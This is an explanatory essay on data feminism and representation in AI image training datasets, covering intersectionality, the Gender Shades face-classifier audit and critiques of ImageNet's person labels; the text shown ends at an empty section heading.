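# Data Feminism and the Question of Who Is Represented in AI Training Data

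## What is data feminism, and what is an image training dataset?

Data feminism is an approach to collecting, analysing and presenting data that starts from the unequal distribution of power. The US-based academics Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein named it and set it out in *Data Feminism* (2020). An image training dataset is a large collection of pictures, usually with some text attached to each, from which a computer program learns to recognise or produce pictures. Data feminism is relevant to these datasets because those used for many image generators come from the open web, where some people appear far more often than others and the text beside a picture may be accurate, insulting or unrelated to it.

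### The book and its definition

D'Ignazio spent fifteen years as a freelance software developer and artist before she became a professor, and she joined MIT's urban studies department around the time the book came out. Klein, who is at Emory University, also worked in software, then studied English at graduate school and wrote about the history of data visualisation. *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism* recounts that in November 2015 both were working on feminist data visualisation without knowing about each other, D'Ignazio for a blog post and Klein for a talk. A mutual friend introduced them. They wrote a short paper together and came to think that a chart is only the last product of a much longer process with its own social and political history, so they widened their subject from charts to data in general.

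D'Ignazio and Klein put a full draft of their book online in autumn 2018 and asked for criticism. FlowingData's *Data Feminism* (2018), a short notice on a data visualisation website, pointed readers to the draft on 6 November. Ten days later, D'Ignazio (2018), in a message titled *Data Feminism*, invited the nettime mailing list to comment until 7 January 2019. Dozens of people commented, and the two revised the draft. MIT Press released the chapters of the book's open-access edition on 16 March 2020.

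D'Ignazio and Klein define data feminism as a way of thinking about the uses and limits of data that draws on direct experience, a commitment to action and intersectional feminist thought (explained below). In practice, the first step is to notice how standard data science reinforces existing inequalities, and the second is to use data science to change the distribution of power. The political aim is part of the definition, so someone who measured inequality with no interest in reducing it would be doing only half of what they describe. They organise their book around seven principles, from "examine power" to "make labor visible".

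Data Feminism argues that its approach is not only about women, nor only for them. Gender inequality involves more than one gender, and gender affects people's lives together with race, class, disability, age and geography. The book treats power as the common factor, and defines it as an arrangement that gives some groups unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems that everyone has to use. It calls a group "minoritized" if a more powerful group devalues it, whatever its size. Women count as minoritized under this definition even though they are a majority of the world's population.

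*Data Feminism* opens with Christine Darden, a Black mathematician who joined NASA's Langley Research Center in 1967. Darden saw that men with mathematics degrees became engineers, while women with the same degrees went to the computing pools and stayed there. She complained and moved to a research group. Later, when her promotions still lagged behind her male colleagues', Gloria Champine, a white colleague in the equal opportunity office, compiled figures on gender and rank into a bar chart. The chart shocked the director of Darden's division, and Darden got her promotion. D'Ignazio and Klein admire the result but also see a problem in it, because Champine probably drew the chart in the knowledge that management would not take Darden's word.

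### Where the ideas come from

Much of the theory comes from Black feminist writers. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group in Boston, issued a statement of its politics. Its members had been marginalized in several movements, because white women dominated the women's movement and men dominated the civil rights and Black nationalist movements. They committed to fighting racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression together, because "the major systems of oppression are interlocking".

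The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later named this idea intersectionality and developed it through court cases. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examines how American judges handled discrimination suits by Black women. The first case it discusses is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which five Black women brought after layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis.

According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. That made 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees, under 2 percent, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22 percent of the population, according to statistics put to the court. When a recession came, the union contract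 required GM to lay off the newest workers first. In January 1974 the layoffs reached people hired as far back as May 1968, and every Black woman in production lost her job. The layoff rule didn't mention race or sex, but the plaintiffs argued that Black women had late hiring dates because GM had earlier excluded them.

In 1976, the district court ruled that the Black women suing GM could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It dismissed the sex claim, partly because GM had employed women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, although those women were white. It thought the race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another suit against GM. When the judge in that suit refused, the court dismissed the race claim too.

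A court that looks at one trait at a time can miss the exclusion of Black women. In a hypothetical plant with 50 white men, 25 Black men and 25 white women, a quarter of the workers are Black and a quarter are women, but none are Black women. Crenshaw concluded that the law had based its idea of sex discrimination on the experience of white women and its idea of race discrimination on that of Black men, and protected Black women only as far as their experience matched one or the other. She compared their position to standing at a crossroads, where traffic may hit a person from any direction or from several at once. Black women, she wrote, sometimes face the discrimination that white women face, sometimes the discrimination that Black men face, often both together, and sometimes a kind directed at Black women in particular, so their disadvantage is not always the sum of the other two.

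GM hired Emma DeGraffenreid on 12 June 1973 and laid her off seven months later. Accounts of the case are often inaccurate, and D'Ignazio and Klein write that GM did not hire her. The true version is more instructive for the study of datasets because the harm came from applying a neutral rule to a record shaped by past exclusion. Critics say something similar happens when a program learns from old data. The Eighth Circuit declined to endorse all of the district court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the dismissal on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw also noted that some courts had accepted that the Civil Rights Act protects Black women as such. So although the case shows how the district court reasoned, it is poor evidence of what American law settled on.

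Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows a practical difficulty with counting people by more than one trait. The court allowed the plaintiff to use only statistics on Black women, and there were so few of them in the relevant jobs that two more promotions would have brought the company up to the expected number. The court did not accept so small a gap as proof of discrimination. Crenshaw objected to the restriction, with good reason, but any court would face the same statistical problem. A more narrowly defined group contains fewer people, which makes it harder to tell exclusion from chance.

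From the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins the book takes the "matrix of domination", a model of power in four domains that Collins proposed in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). D'Ignazio and Klein illustrate it in *The Power Chapter*, the first chapter of their book, with the history of voting in the United States:

- The structural domain consists of laws and policies. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 brought the word "male" into the Constitution's provisions on voting.
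- The disciplinary domain is administration, which can keep people out without any law that names them. Photo ID rules and the removal of names from voter rolls fall hardest on people with little money or time.
- The hegemonic domain is culture and media. In a pamphlet of the 1910s, opponents of women's suffrage told women: "You do not need a ballot to clean out your sink spout."
- The interpersonal domain is what happens to a particular person, such as an hourly worker who loses half a day's pay in the queue at a polling station.

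The model applies fairly easily to image datasets. Copyright and privacy law belong to the structural domain, the rules of an automatic filter to the disciplinary domain, and stereotypes in captions to the hegemonic domain. The interpersonal domain includes the experience of someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a person like herself and gets a caricature.

The last borrowed idea, from Haraway's (1988) *Situated Knowledges*, is that all knowledge comes from some position. Haraway attacked "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", the pretence that an observer has no body, place or interests. She argued that an observer who admits to a position can answer for what she sees and fails to see. Haraway wanted better accounts of a real world and called her position a form of objectivity. She rejected relativism, the view that every opinion is as good as any other, as another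 god trick, a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally. She thought there was good reason to trust the view from below, since people without power are less likely to fall for the trick. But she warned against romanticising it, because the standpoints of the subjugated are not "innocent" and need the same scrutiny as others.

D'Ignazio and Klein apply this idea to charts and maps, whose clean lines hide who chose the data and the questions. Haraway rejects the god trick altogether, but they accept a view from above when it helps people who rarely get to make maps.

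### How an image generator learns from captions

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written prompt. It learns from image–text pairs, each a picture stored with words that accompanied it. The words may be a caption or "alt text", a description that a web page's maker can attach to a picture for blind readers who use screen-reading software. But much alt text has other purposes. Shops fill it with product names, and some site owners fill it with terms they hope will attract search engines.

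Older image datasets were mostly labelled collections, of which ImageNet is the best known. Their makers draw up a list of categories, and people then assign pictures to each one. A web-scraped dataset is made by a program that goes through web pages in bulk and records each picture it finds along with the text attached to it. The vocabulary therefore comes from millions of people who were writing for their own purposes, and critics have no list of categories to read and dispute, as they do with a labelled collection.

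Image training datasets have grown too large for anyone to look at every picture. Crawford, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, traces the growth from Caltech 101, which had under 10,000 images in 2003, through ImageNet, with almost 14 million by 2010, to LAION-5B, with more than five billion image-caption pairs in 2022, and CommonPool, with 12.8 billion in 2023. At ten seconds an image, she calculates, a viewer would need four and a half years for ImageNet and 1,584 years for LAION-5B. Crawford describes training on such data as unsupervised because nobody labels the pictures for training. That fairly describes the labour but may give the wrong idea of the learning, since the model still learns from the captions which words go with which pictures. In effect, the people who wrote the captions labelled the pictures without knowing it.

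Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, learn by diffusion. In each round of training, the program takes a picture from the dataset and adds random noise, like the static on an old television. A separate text encoder converts the picture's caption into a list of numbers. The model uses the noisy picture and these numbers to estimate what noise the program added, and the program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce its error. After a great many rounds, the model is good at removing noise in a way that fits the caption. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

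Every image-caption pair in the dataset adjusts the same model, so the make-up of the data affects the output. If nine in ten of the pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, then about nine in ten of the adjustments that involve the word come from pictures of women. The model will probably draw mostly women when a prompt mentions a nurse without specifying gender. Researchers have to measure whether it does so nine times in ten or more often, because the proportion can't be deduced from the training method. Other material also influences the output. Developers usually train the text encoder beforehand on separate data, much of it also from the web, and some replace scraped captions with ones written by another model.

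Developers filter scraped data before training on it. The scraped pairs of images and text include broken images, irrelevant text, pornography and worse, and there are billions of them, too many to sort by hand. Developers therefore use other models to score each pair, for instance on how well the text matches the image, how likely the image is to be unsafe, or how attractive people would find it, and discard pairs that score on the wrong side of a cut-off. Crawford quotes the claim in a leaked 2023 Google memo that "data quality scales better than data size", which suggests that the industry had begun to give filtering choices more weight.

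A filter can change who is in a dataset without any rule about people. Suppose that pictures of some group make up 10 percent of the scraped pairs, and that 30 percent of them pass the filter, against 40 percent of the rest. The group's share then falls to about 7.7 percent. A scoring model that learned mostly from English captions or Western photographs could produce a gap of that kind unintentionally. (Developers also block certain prompts and finished pictures once a generator is in use. That affects what users see and leaves the training data as they were.)

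### Three meanings of "represented"

People who say that a dataset represents a group badly may be referring to how much the group appears in the data, how it is depicted, or how much say it has in how the data are made. Each of these requires different evidence, and improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

A group's presence in a dataset is measured by how many pictures show its members and what share of all the pictures those make up. *DeGraffenreid* illustrates why the count has to cover combinations of traits, since a dataset may have many women and many Black people but very few Black women.

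Depiction concerns what the pictures show people doing and what words go with them. *The Power Chapter* cites an example from Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. As recently as 2016, a Google search for "three Black teenagers" returned mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome stock photographs. Both groups were present in the results, so counting them would not have revealed the problem. Adding more mugshots would have increased the presence of Black teenagers but made their depiction worse.

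Having a say means taking part in decisions about what to collect, how to describe it and what to throw away. D'Ignazio and Klein cite figures from around 2018, when women held 26 percent of computing and mathematical jobs in the United States and made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. They argue that people in dominant positions are badly placed to notice harms they never experience, which they call the "privilege hazard". The staffing figures show who was making the decisions, but it would take separate evidence to show that a different staff would have built a different dataset. Employment is also only one way to have a say. A person whose holiday photographs end up in a scraped dataset is present in it, but in most cases nobody asked her, and she has no practical way to correct the caption.

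People who have a say in how they are represented may choose to limit what is shown about them. D'Ignazio and Klein describe a map of Indigenous place names in Canada by Margaret Pearce, a cartographer and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation. Pearce spent fifteen months gathering the names and asked permission for each one. She left out English translations where communities did not want them, and she drew the map at a scale too coarse to show the exact location of any site.

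## How does data feminism examine a dataset?

D'Ignazio and Klein examine data using seven principles. They wrote these for data work in general, so the principles need some adapting to apply to images. The first two columns below follow the definitions in their introduction, and the third turns each principle into a question about an image dataset.

| Principle | What it asks for | A question for an image dataset |
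|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Analyse how power operates in the world | Who paid for the dataset, who built it and who gains from its use? |
| Challenge power | Push back against unequal power and work toward justice | If an audit finds harm, can the people harmed make the owner change anything? |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Value what people know from living in their own bodies | Has anyone asked the people in the pictures how they feel about appearing there? |
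| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Challenge the gender binary and other oppressive ways of classifying | Which categories do the labels force on people, and who fits none of them? |
| Embrace pluralism | Combine many perspectives, with priority to local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge | Who would have described these pictures differently, and did the makers consult them? |
| Consider context | Treat data as products of unequal social relations | Where did each picture come from, and why did someone write its caption? |
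| Make labor visible | Recognise and value everyone whose work goes into data | Who took, labelled and checked the pictures, and what did they earn? |

Only a few of these questions have answers in the dataset itself. Anyone with the files can read the labels and count the faces, but finding out who paid or what the labellers earned takes company records and interviews, and a company may refuse both. The principles can also conflict. Considering context supports recording who is in a picture and where it comes from, but the people in it may not want such a record to exist. Giving priority to local and experiential knowledge settles some of these conflicts, but it helps less when people in the same community disagree.

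### By whom, for whom and in whose interests

The other principles start from the first, which D'Ignazio and Klein break into three questions in *The Power Chapter*: who does the work and who is pushed out, who benefits and who loses, and whose priorities are turned into products.

Asking who does the work leads back to the privilege hazard, which D'Ignazio and Klein explain by imagining a straight white man with technical credentials who lives in the United States. Banks want his business, people smile when he holds his girlfriend's hand in public, and providing his social security number is a formality when he starts a job. He doesn't notice how easily he gets around, and he finds it hard to imagine that others have more difficulty. One such person on a team may do little damage, but if nearly everyone is like him, the team is unlikely to spot a fault in the product before it reaches users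 around the world.

*Data Feminism* discusses an Amazon program for screening job applicants, which became public in 2018. Amazon had trained it on the résumés of past applicants, most of them men, and it marked down graduates of women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women". Amazon cancelled the project. The case is better evidence for the influence of training data than for the influence of staff, since a program trained on those résumés could have learned to prefer men whoever built it. If nobody foresaw the problem, the privilege hazard would explain why.

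D'Ignazio and Klein point out that large-scale data work is expensive, so it mostly serves the priorities of institutions that can pay for it. They summarize these priorities as science for universities, surveillance for governments and selling for corporations. They use pregnancy in the United States as an example. In 2018 the country still had no national system for tracking complications in pregnancy and childbirth, although it had long tracked hip replacements and heart attacks. The retailer Target, meanwhile, had built a model that used about twenty-five products in a customer's purchase history to estimate whether she was pregnant and when she was due. A father in Minneapolis complained to his local store about the baby-clothes coupons it was sending his teenage daughter, who turned out to be pregnant.

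### Missing data and unwanted data

Asking who benefits also means considering people about whom nobody has collected data. The artist Mimi Onuoha listed such gaps in *The Library of Missing Datasets* (2016), which she also built as a physical object. AIGA Eye on Design, a design publication, describes a plain white filing cabinet of empty folders with handwritten labels such as "Publicly available gun trace data". *From Metadata to Missing Data*, a set of teaching notes, quotes some of Onuoha's explanations for the gaps. She says that those who have the resources to collect the data may have no incentive to do so, and that some things are hard to count simply.

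Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Missing Data*, define the idea more politically. They consider data missing when a group demands that an institution record and publish them and the institution has not properly done so. This includes data that are sparse, neglected, hard to obtain or deleted. In 2021, for example, 11 of Brazil's 26 states did not collect or did not share the race of people killed by their police. In the available data, 81.5 percent of the victims were Black. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues call the neglect strategic because it shields the police from scrutiny. The gap does have that effect, but poor administration could also cause it, so showing intent would require evidence about officials' decisions.

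Under this definition, a gap is not always a loss. A community may deliberately withhold information about itself from the state to keep it safe, and the state would then see those data as missing.

The opposite problem is that institutions hold too much data on some people. *The Power Chapter* cites an example from Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, in which the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a model to predict the risk of child abuse in a household. Poor parents relied on public services, so the model had their Medicaid histories and their records from drug treatment and mental health programmes, but it had little data on parents who could afford private doctors and therapists. The more data the county had on a family, the more likely the model was to rate the family as high risk. Eubanks argues that the model confused "parenting while poor with poor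 parenting".

A group may have both problems at once. Onuoha devoted a second version of her library to Blackness, and The Glass Room's *The Library of Missing Data Sets 2.0* quotes her view that Black people are "both over-collected and under-represented" in American datasets. Others gather a great deal of data about Black people, who seldom have any control over how it is collected or used.

The people who would gain most from being counted are also the people whom counting puts in most danger, as Klein and D'Ignazio explain in *Data Feminism for AI* (2024). They call this the paradox of exposure. A register of trans patients could help a health service plan their care, but it could also help a hostile government find them. The problem is especially serious with pictures of faces, because a face identifies a person and she cannot change it as she would a password.

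### The Gender Shades study

The book's main example of examining a dataset began with a class project. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, was using face-analysis software that detected her lighter-skinned collaborators but not her. The software did detect a face she drew on her hand and a white mask she put on.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then systematically tested gender classification, a related task in which a program labels a photographed face male or female.

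The two researchers started with two benchmarks, collections of pictures that developers use to test facial analysis programs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government standards body, had released the first, IJB-A, in 2015, and the benchmark's makers had meant it to be geographically diverse. The second, Adience, was from 2014. One of the researchers rated a photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use for skin type. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

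Darker-skinned people were scarce in both benchmarks, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations toward either end of the skin-type scale. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels. The table shows the percentage of people in each benchmark who belong to each group.

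| Benchmark | People rated | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.4 |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |

Crenshaw's point about combined traits applies to IJB-A. About a fifth of the people in it have darker skin and about a quarter are women, but fewer than one in twenty are darker-skinned women. A developer whose system got every one of these women's faces wrong could still report an accuracy above 95 percent.

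In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran their portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the percentages of each group that the classifiers got wrong:

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
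| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3 percent of the benchmark but 61 to 72 percent of the errors. Looking at skin type alone would have been misleading about Face++, which did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

The portraits might have caused some of this, because those from the European parliaments tended to have higher resolution and steadier poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable resolution and showed the widest range of skin types. The pattern held there. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and none of the other South Africans. The check is useful, although only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin.

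The study does not establish what caused the errors, because none of the companies disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the make-up of benchmarks and the errors of products, but they could only guess how the training data was connected to those errors. They suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

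The study also fits poorly with the principle about binaries. Its benchmark used two gender labels because the classifiers did, and Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that this view was reductionist and did not address transgender identities. Klein and D'Ignazio have since rejected gender classification altogether, arguing that neither sex nor gender is a fixed property that software could detect. If they are right, even a gender classifier that worked equally well on everyone would be a mistake.

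### Does the book report the study correctly?

*The Power Chapter* gets the general finding right and several details wrong. It credits Buolamwini with discovering that a common test dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was 78 percent male and 84 percent white. Han and Jain estimated those figures in 2014 (77.5 and 83.5 percent before rounding), and Buolamwini and Gebru cite their estimate. The book's figure of 4 percent for darker-skinned women is correct for IJB-A, although a caption in *Gender Shades* mistakenly attributes it to Adience.

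D'Ignazio and Klein write that the classifiers got darker-skinned women wrong "up to forty-four times" as often as lighter-skinned men, but *Gender Shades* contains no such figure. Dividing the worst error rate for darker-skinned women (34.7 percent) by the worst for lighter-skinned men (0.8 percent) gives the nearest match, about 43, but the first rate is IBM's and the second is Face++'s. For IBM alone the ratio is over 100, and for Microsoft there is no ratio because its classifier made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Ratios are a poor measure here anyway. The benchmark has about 385 lighter-skinned men, so IBM's 0.3 percent error rate represents one mistake. A second mistake would have halved IBM's ratio but barely changed the difference between its error rates, which is 34.4 percentage points.

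Other mistakes matter more for the argument about datasets. Buolamwini and Gebru examined test data, and the products they tested classified gender. D'Ignazio and Klein write instead that the two found too many pale and male faces in the training data for face detection. A skewed benchmark can keep developers from noticing that a program does badly on some faces, but only training data can teach the program to do so.

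D'Ignazio and Klein also call the case "the privilege hazard in action", because they say no coder, tester or user had identified such a problem or thought to look for it. This claim is too strong, since Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which face recognition was less accurate for women, Black people and young adults, and a 2015 NIST report in which gender classifiers did worse on women. Their contribution was to break the errors down by gender and skin type together. The companies sold products with large gaps in accuracy, so the privilege hazard may describe their staff. But some researchers had already noticed part of the problem, which suggests that the companies also lacked a reason to act on it.

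### What later tests of face analysis found

Publicity seems to have given the companies a reason to improve their systems. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had released new versions by 21 August 2018, when researchers repeated the test on the same benchmark. The gap in error rates between the worst-served and best-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively, and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. This contrast suggests that publicity mattered, but without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, there is no way to tell how much they had improved.

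IBM reported that its program had a 3.5 percent error rate on darker-skinned women, while outside researchers measured 17.0 percent. The figures differed largely because IBM counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99 percent confidence, and the outside researchers counted all of them.

Face recognition remained less accurate for some groups after gender classification improved. In 2019 NIST evaluated 189 algorithms on tasks that included deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as Caucasian faces, depending on the algorithm, and African American women regularly had the highest rates of false matches. These tests covered software from 2017 to 2019, and the products have changed since.

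### Why a more diverse dataset may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to collect more pictures of the people the software fails. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a database of one million faces taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Users had posted the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants such a licence. The people in the pictures had no part in it, and the photographers could hardly have known that their pictures would be used for face recognition.

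*The Power Chapter* gives a starker example, from the journalist Amy Hawkins. CloudWalk, a Chinese startup, needed more images of people of African descent and signed a deal to get them from the government of Zimbabwe. In return, Zimbabwe was to receive a national facial database and surveillance equipment for airports, railways and bus stations. CloudWalk also supplied face recognition to the Chinese police, and Human Rights Watch voiced concern about the deal. The deal might make CloudWalk's software more accurate on Black faces, which could count as progress on the measure that *Gender Shades* made famous. But it would also help a government with a dismal human rights record track its citizens, who had no say in the exchange.

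Some people would rather stay hard for software to recognise. When Buolamwini and Gebru announced their results on Twitter, an Indigenous veteran of the US Marines replied that he hoped the software would have trouble with his face too, because the police might use it to catalogue peaceful protesters.

But inaccuracy also harms people. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that a false match from a security video could lead to a wrongful accusation. They also cite an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to a face recognition search. The disagreement is largely about whether the police will use the software anyway. If they will, better accuracy protects innocent people from false matches. But fixing the errors also takes away one of campaigners' best arguments, which matters if they have a real chance of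 stopping the software's use.

Buolamwini measured errors in face analysis and called for a moratorium on its use in policing. In June 2020, after mass protests over race and policing in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its own until a federal law regulated the technology. By then Microsoft had nearly closed its gap on the gender benchmark, so accuracy on that task can't have been its only concern.

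D'Ignazio and Klein build a general argument on such cases in *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, the second chapter of their book. They set the usual vocabulary of data ethics beside a vocabulary of data justice:

| Data ethics | Data justice |
|---|---|
| Bias | Oppression |
| Fairness | Equity |
| Transparency | Reflexivity |
| Accountability | Co-liberation |
| Knowing how an algorithm works | Knowing the history, culture and context around it |

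D'Ignazio and Klein object to the terms on the left because those terms place the source of a problem in a flawed person or technology, so that fixing the person or technology appears to solve it. The terms on the right start from unequal power between groups, which in their view produces the flaws. Reflexivity means reflecting on one's own position in that arrangement and taking responsibility for it. Co-liberation is the idea that dominant groups would also gain from ending oppression, so working against it is not charity. D'Ignazio and Klein say that people should still correct biased datasets, but they think that doing so is inadequate on its own.

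The difference between fairness and equity affects how someone might assemble a dataset. *Data Feminism* describes equal treatment as considering only the present and ignoring how people reached their current positions, while equity takes that history into account. It uses an example from the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, in which a university that excluded women for decades might, on a restorative view, admit a class of 90 percent women and people of color. By the same reasoning, the maker of an image dataset who wanted equality might match each group's share of today's population, while one who wanted equity might include more pictures of people whom earlier photographers ignored. The second dataset would represent the present population less accurately, so its maker would have to decide what the dataset was for.

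Face analysis supports part of this argument. Microsoft nearly closed its gap within months by technical means, so fixing a large disparity doesn't always require social change. CloudWalk's deal shows why a smaller disparity may still leave people worse off. The claim about root causes depends on how much of the original gap came from oppression in society and how much from careless testing, and we can't determine that from either case.

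### From data science to AI

When Klein and D'Ignazio revisited their seven principles in 2024, they kept them all but changed the emphasis of the first, examining power. They explain that the book had only touched on corporate interests, and that companies had since achieved a "near-total 'capture'" of AI research and deployment, so examining power has to include examining money. A company that answers to shareholders decides which data are worth collecting, which models to train and which users to serve, and it can leave others to bear the consequences. They read Onuoha's empty folders as a record of subjects that nobody with the means considered worth the expense.

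Klein and D'Ignazio use housing as an example. American landlords can buy automated screening services that rate prospective tenants on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. Many of these records are of poor quality, and racial inequality in housing and policing shapes their contents. Tenants have no comparable tool for finding out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. A more accurate screening service would not change that imbalance, and Klein and D'Ignazio would prefer designers to build tools for tenants.

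They also call AI models "status quo machines" because the models learn from a past full of inequality and, they say, generate output from the centre of a probability distribution. The first reason holds for any model trained on historical data, but the second is too simple for image generators, which start from random noise and can produce many different pictures for one prompt.

Klein and D'Ignazio tentatively propose two further principles, one of which concerns the environment. Data centres use electricity and water, and climate change does most harm in poorer countries that contributed least to it. Within those countries, they argue, its effects also differ by gender. They cite Google's use of 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, up 20 percent on the year before, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't isolate AI's share. They have not yet worded the principle, but suggest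 drawing on ecofeminist scholarship and on Indigenous feminists in Latin America who treat body and land as connected.

The other principle Klein and D'Ignazio propose is consent. They start from the definition used by Planned Parenthood, the US reproductive health organisation, under which consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Scraping photographs meets almost none of these conditions. Someone who posted a holiday picture in 2012 could not have agreed specifically to its use in training an image generator, and deleting the picture now would not undo what a model has already learned from it. Klein and D'Ignazio have in mind both sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated pornographic images of real people, and the collection of family photos, artwork and blog posts without their creators' knowledge.

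They nevertheless have doubts about consent, noting that feminist critics find it too individualistic, too simple and too binary, and that it can reinforce a stereotype of aggressive men and gatekeeping women while ignoring queer relationships. They still think a principle may be useful if it rests on a broader form of consent, such as collective or interdependent consent, but they do not work out who would consent on a group's behalf or what would happen to members who disagreed. This problem can arise even with a family photograph. The aunt who posted it may be happy for anyone to use it, but her brother may object, and the baby in his arms is too young to have a view.

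## What did critics find in the labels of ImageNet?

ImageNet was one of the most influential image datasets of the 2010s, and its labels for people included insults, medical conditions and judgements of character. Critics could find these labels by reading its list of categories. Its makers have since removed most of the categories for people, but many developers kept using the old list.

### How its makers built ImageNet

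*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea for ImageNet to a conversation at Princeton between the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the linguist Christiane Fellbaum. Fellbaum worked on WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller had developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms and places concepts under broader ones, so "coffee table" comes under "table". Fellbaum told Li about an abandoned plan to find a picture for every concept in WordNet. Li decided to collect many pictures for each concept to "map out the entire world of objects".

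Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, whose team includes Li, describe three steps:

- The makers took their categories from WordNet's nouns.
- They looked up each noun on several image search engines, adding related terms and translating the search into other languages.
- They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results, because only about one search result in ten showed the right thing. A worker saw one category with its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed it. A picture went into the dataset if enough workers agreed.

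The finished dataset had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. From 2010 to 2017 an annual competition used 1,000 of the categories to compare image recognition programs. A neural network won in 2012 by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to that method.

### How insults became labels

WordNet, like other dictionaries, includes insults because people use them. ImageNet's makers took WordNet's nouns for people as well as for objects, which gave them 2,832 categories of person. In 2009 they removed any of these whose definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but the filter missed insults that WordNet's editors had not marked.

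The workers' checks did not catch the rest, because workers were asked which pictures showed the concept, not whether a picture could show it. ImageNet's makers required more agreement for concepts that were harder to picture, which should have left such categories with few images or none, but Yang and colleagues found that many passed anyway. Agreement is a weak safeguard in any case, because people who share a stereotype will agree on which stranger looks like a loser.

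The history also complicates the idea of the privilege hazard. Li led the project, and Denton and colleagues repeat a report that reviewers said the only redeeming feature of her grant applications was that she was a woman. Having a woman in charge did not keep misogynist insults out of the dataset, though one case can't show that the make-up of a team is irrelevant.

### What Crawford and Paglen found

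The best-known critique is *Excavating AI*, which Crawford and the artist Paglen published in September 2019 after spending two years looking at hundreds of image collections. They examined ImageNet's hierarchy, categories and individual pictures.

In ImageNet's hierarchy, "hermaphrodite" came under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist". The categories included "bad person", "failure", "hypocrite" and "unskilled person", as well as many racial and national groups. A picture of a child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and one of a young woman lying on a beach towel was labeled "kleptomaniac".

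Crawford and Paglen's main argument is that ImageNet sorted people into categories that a photograph cannot show. It had a category for debtors, although a person's face does not reveal whether they are in debt. It also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, who cannot be told apart by appearance. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. The argument is a good one, and it applies to inoffensive labels such as "debtor" as well as to insults.

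Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen also built a website, ImageNet Roulette, to demonstrate the problem. They trained a model on only the "person" categories. When a user uploaded a photograph, the program found the face and labeled it. The site showed that a model will apply offensive labels to people if its training data do. But few developers would train a model on those categories alone, so the site was poor evidence of how ordinary products behaved.

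### The maintainers' revision

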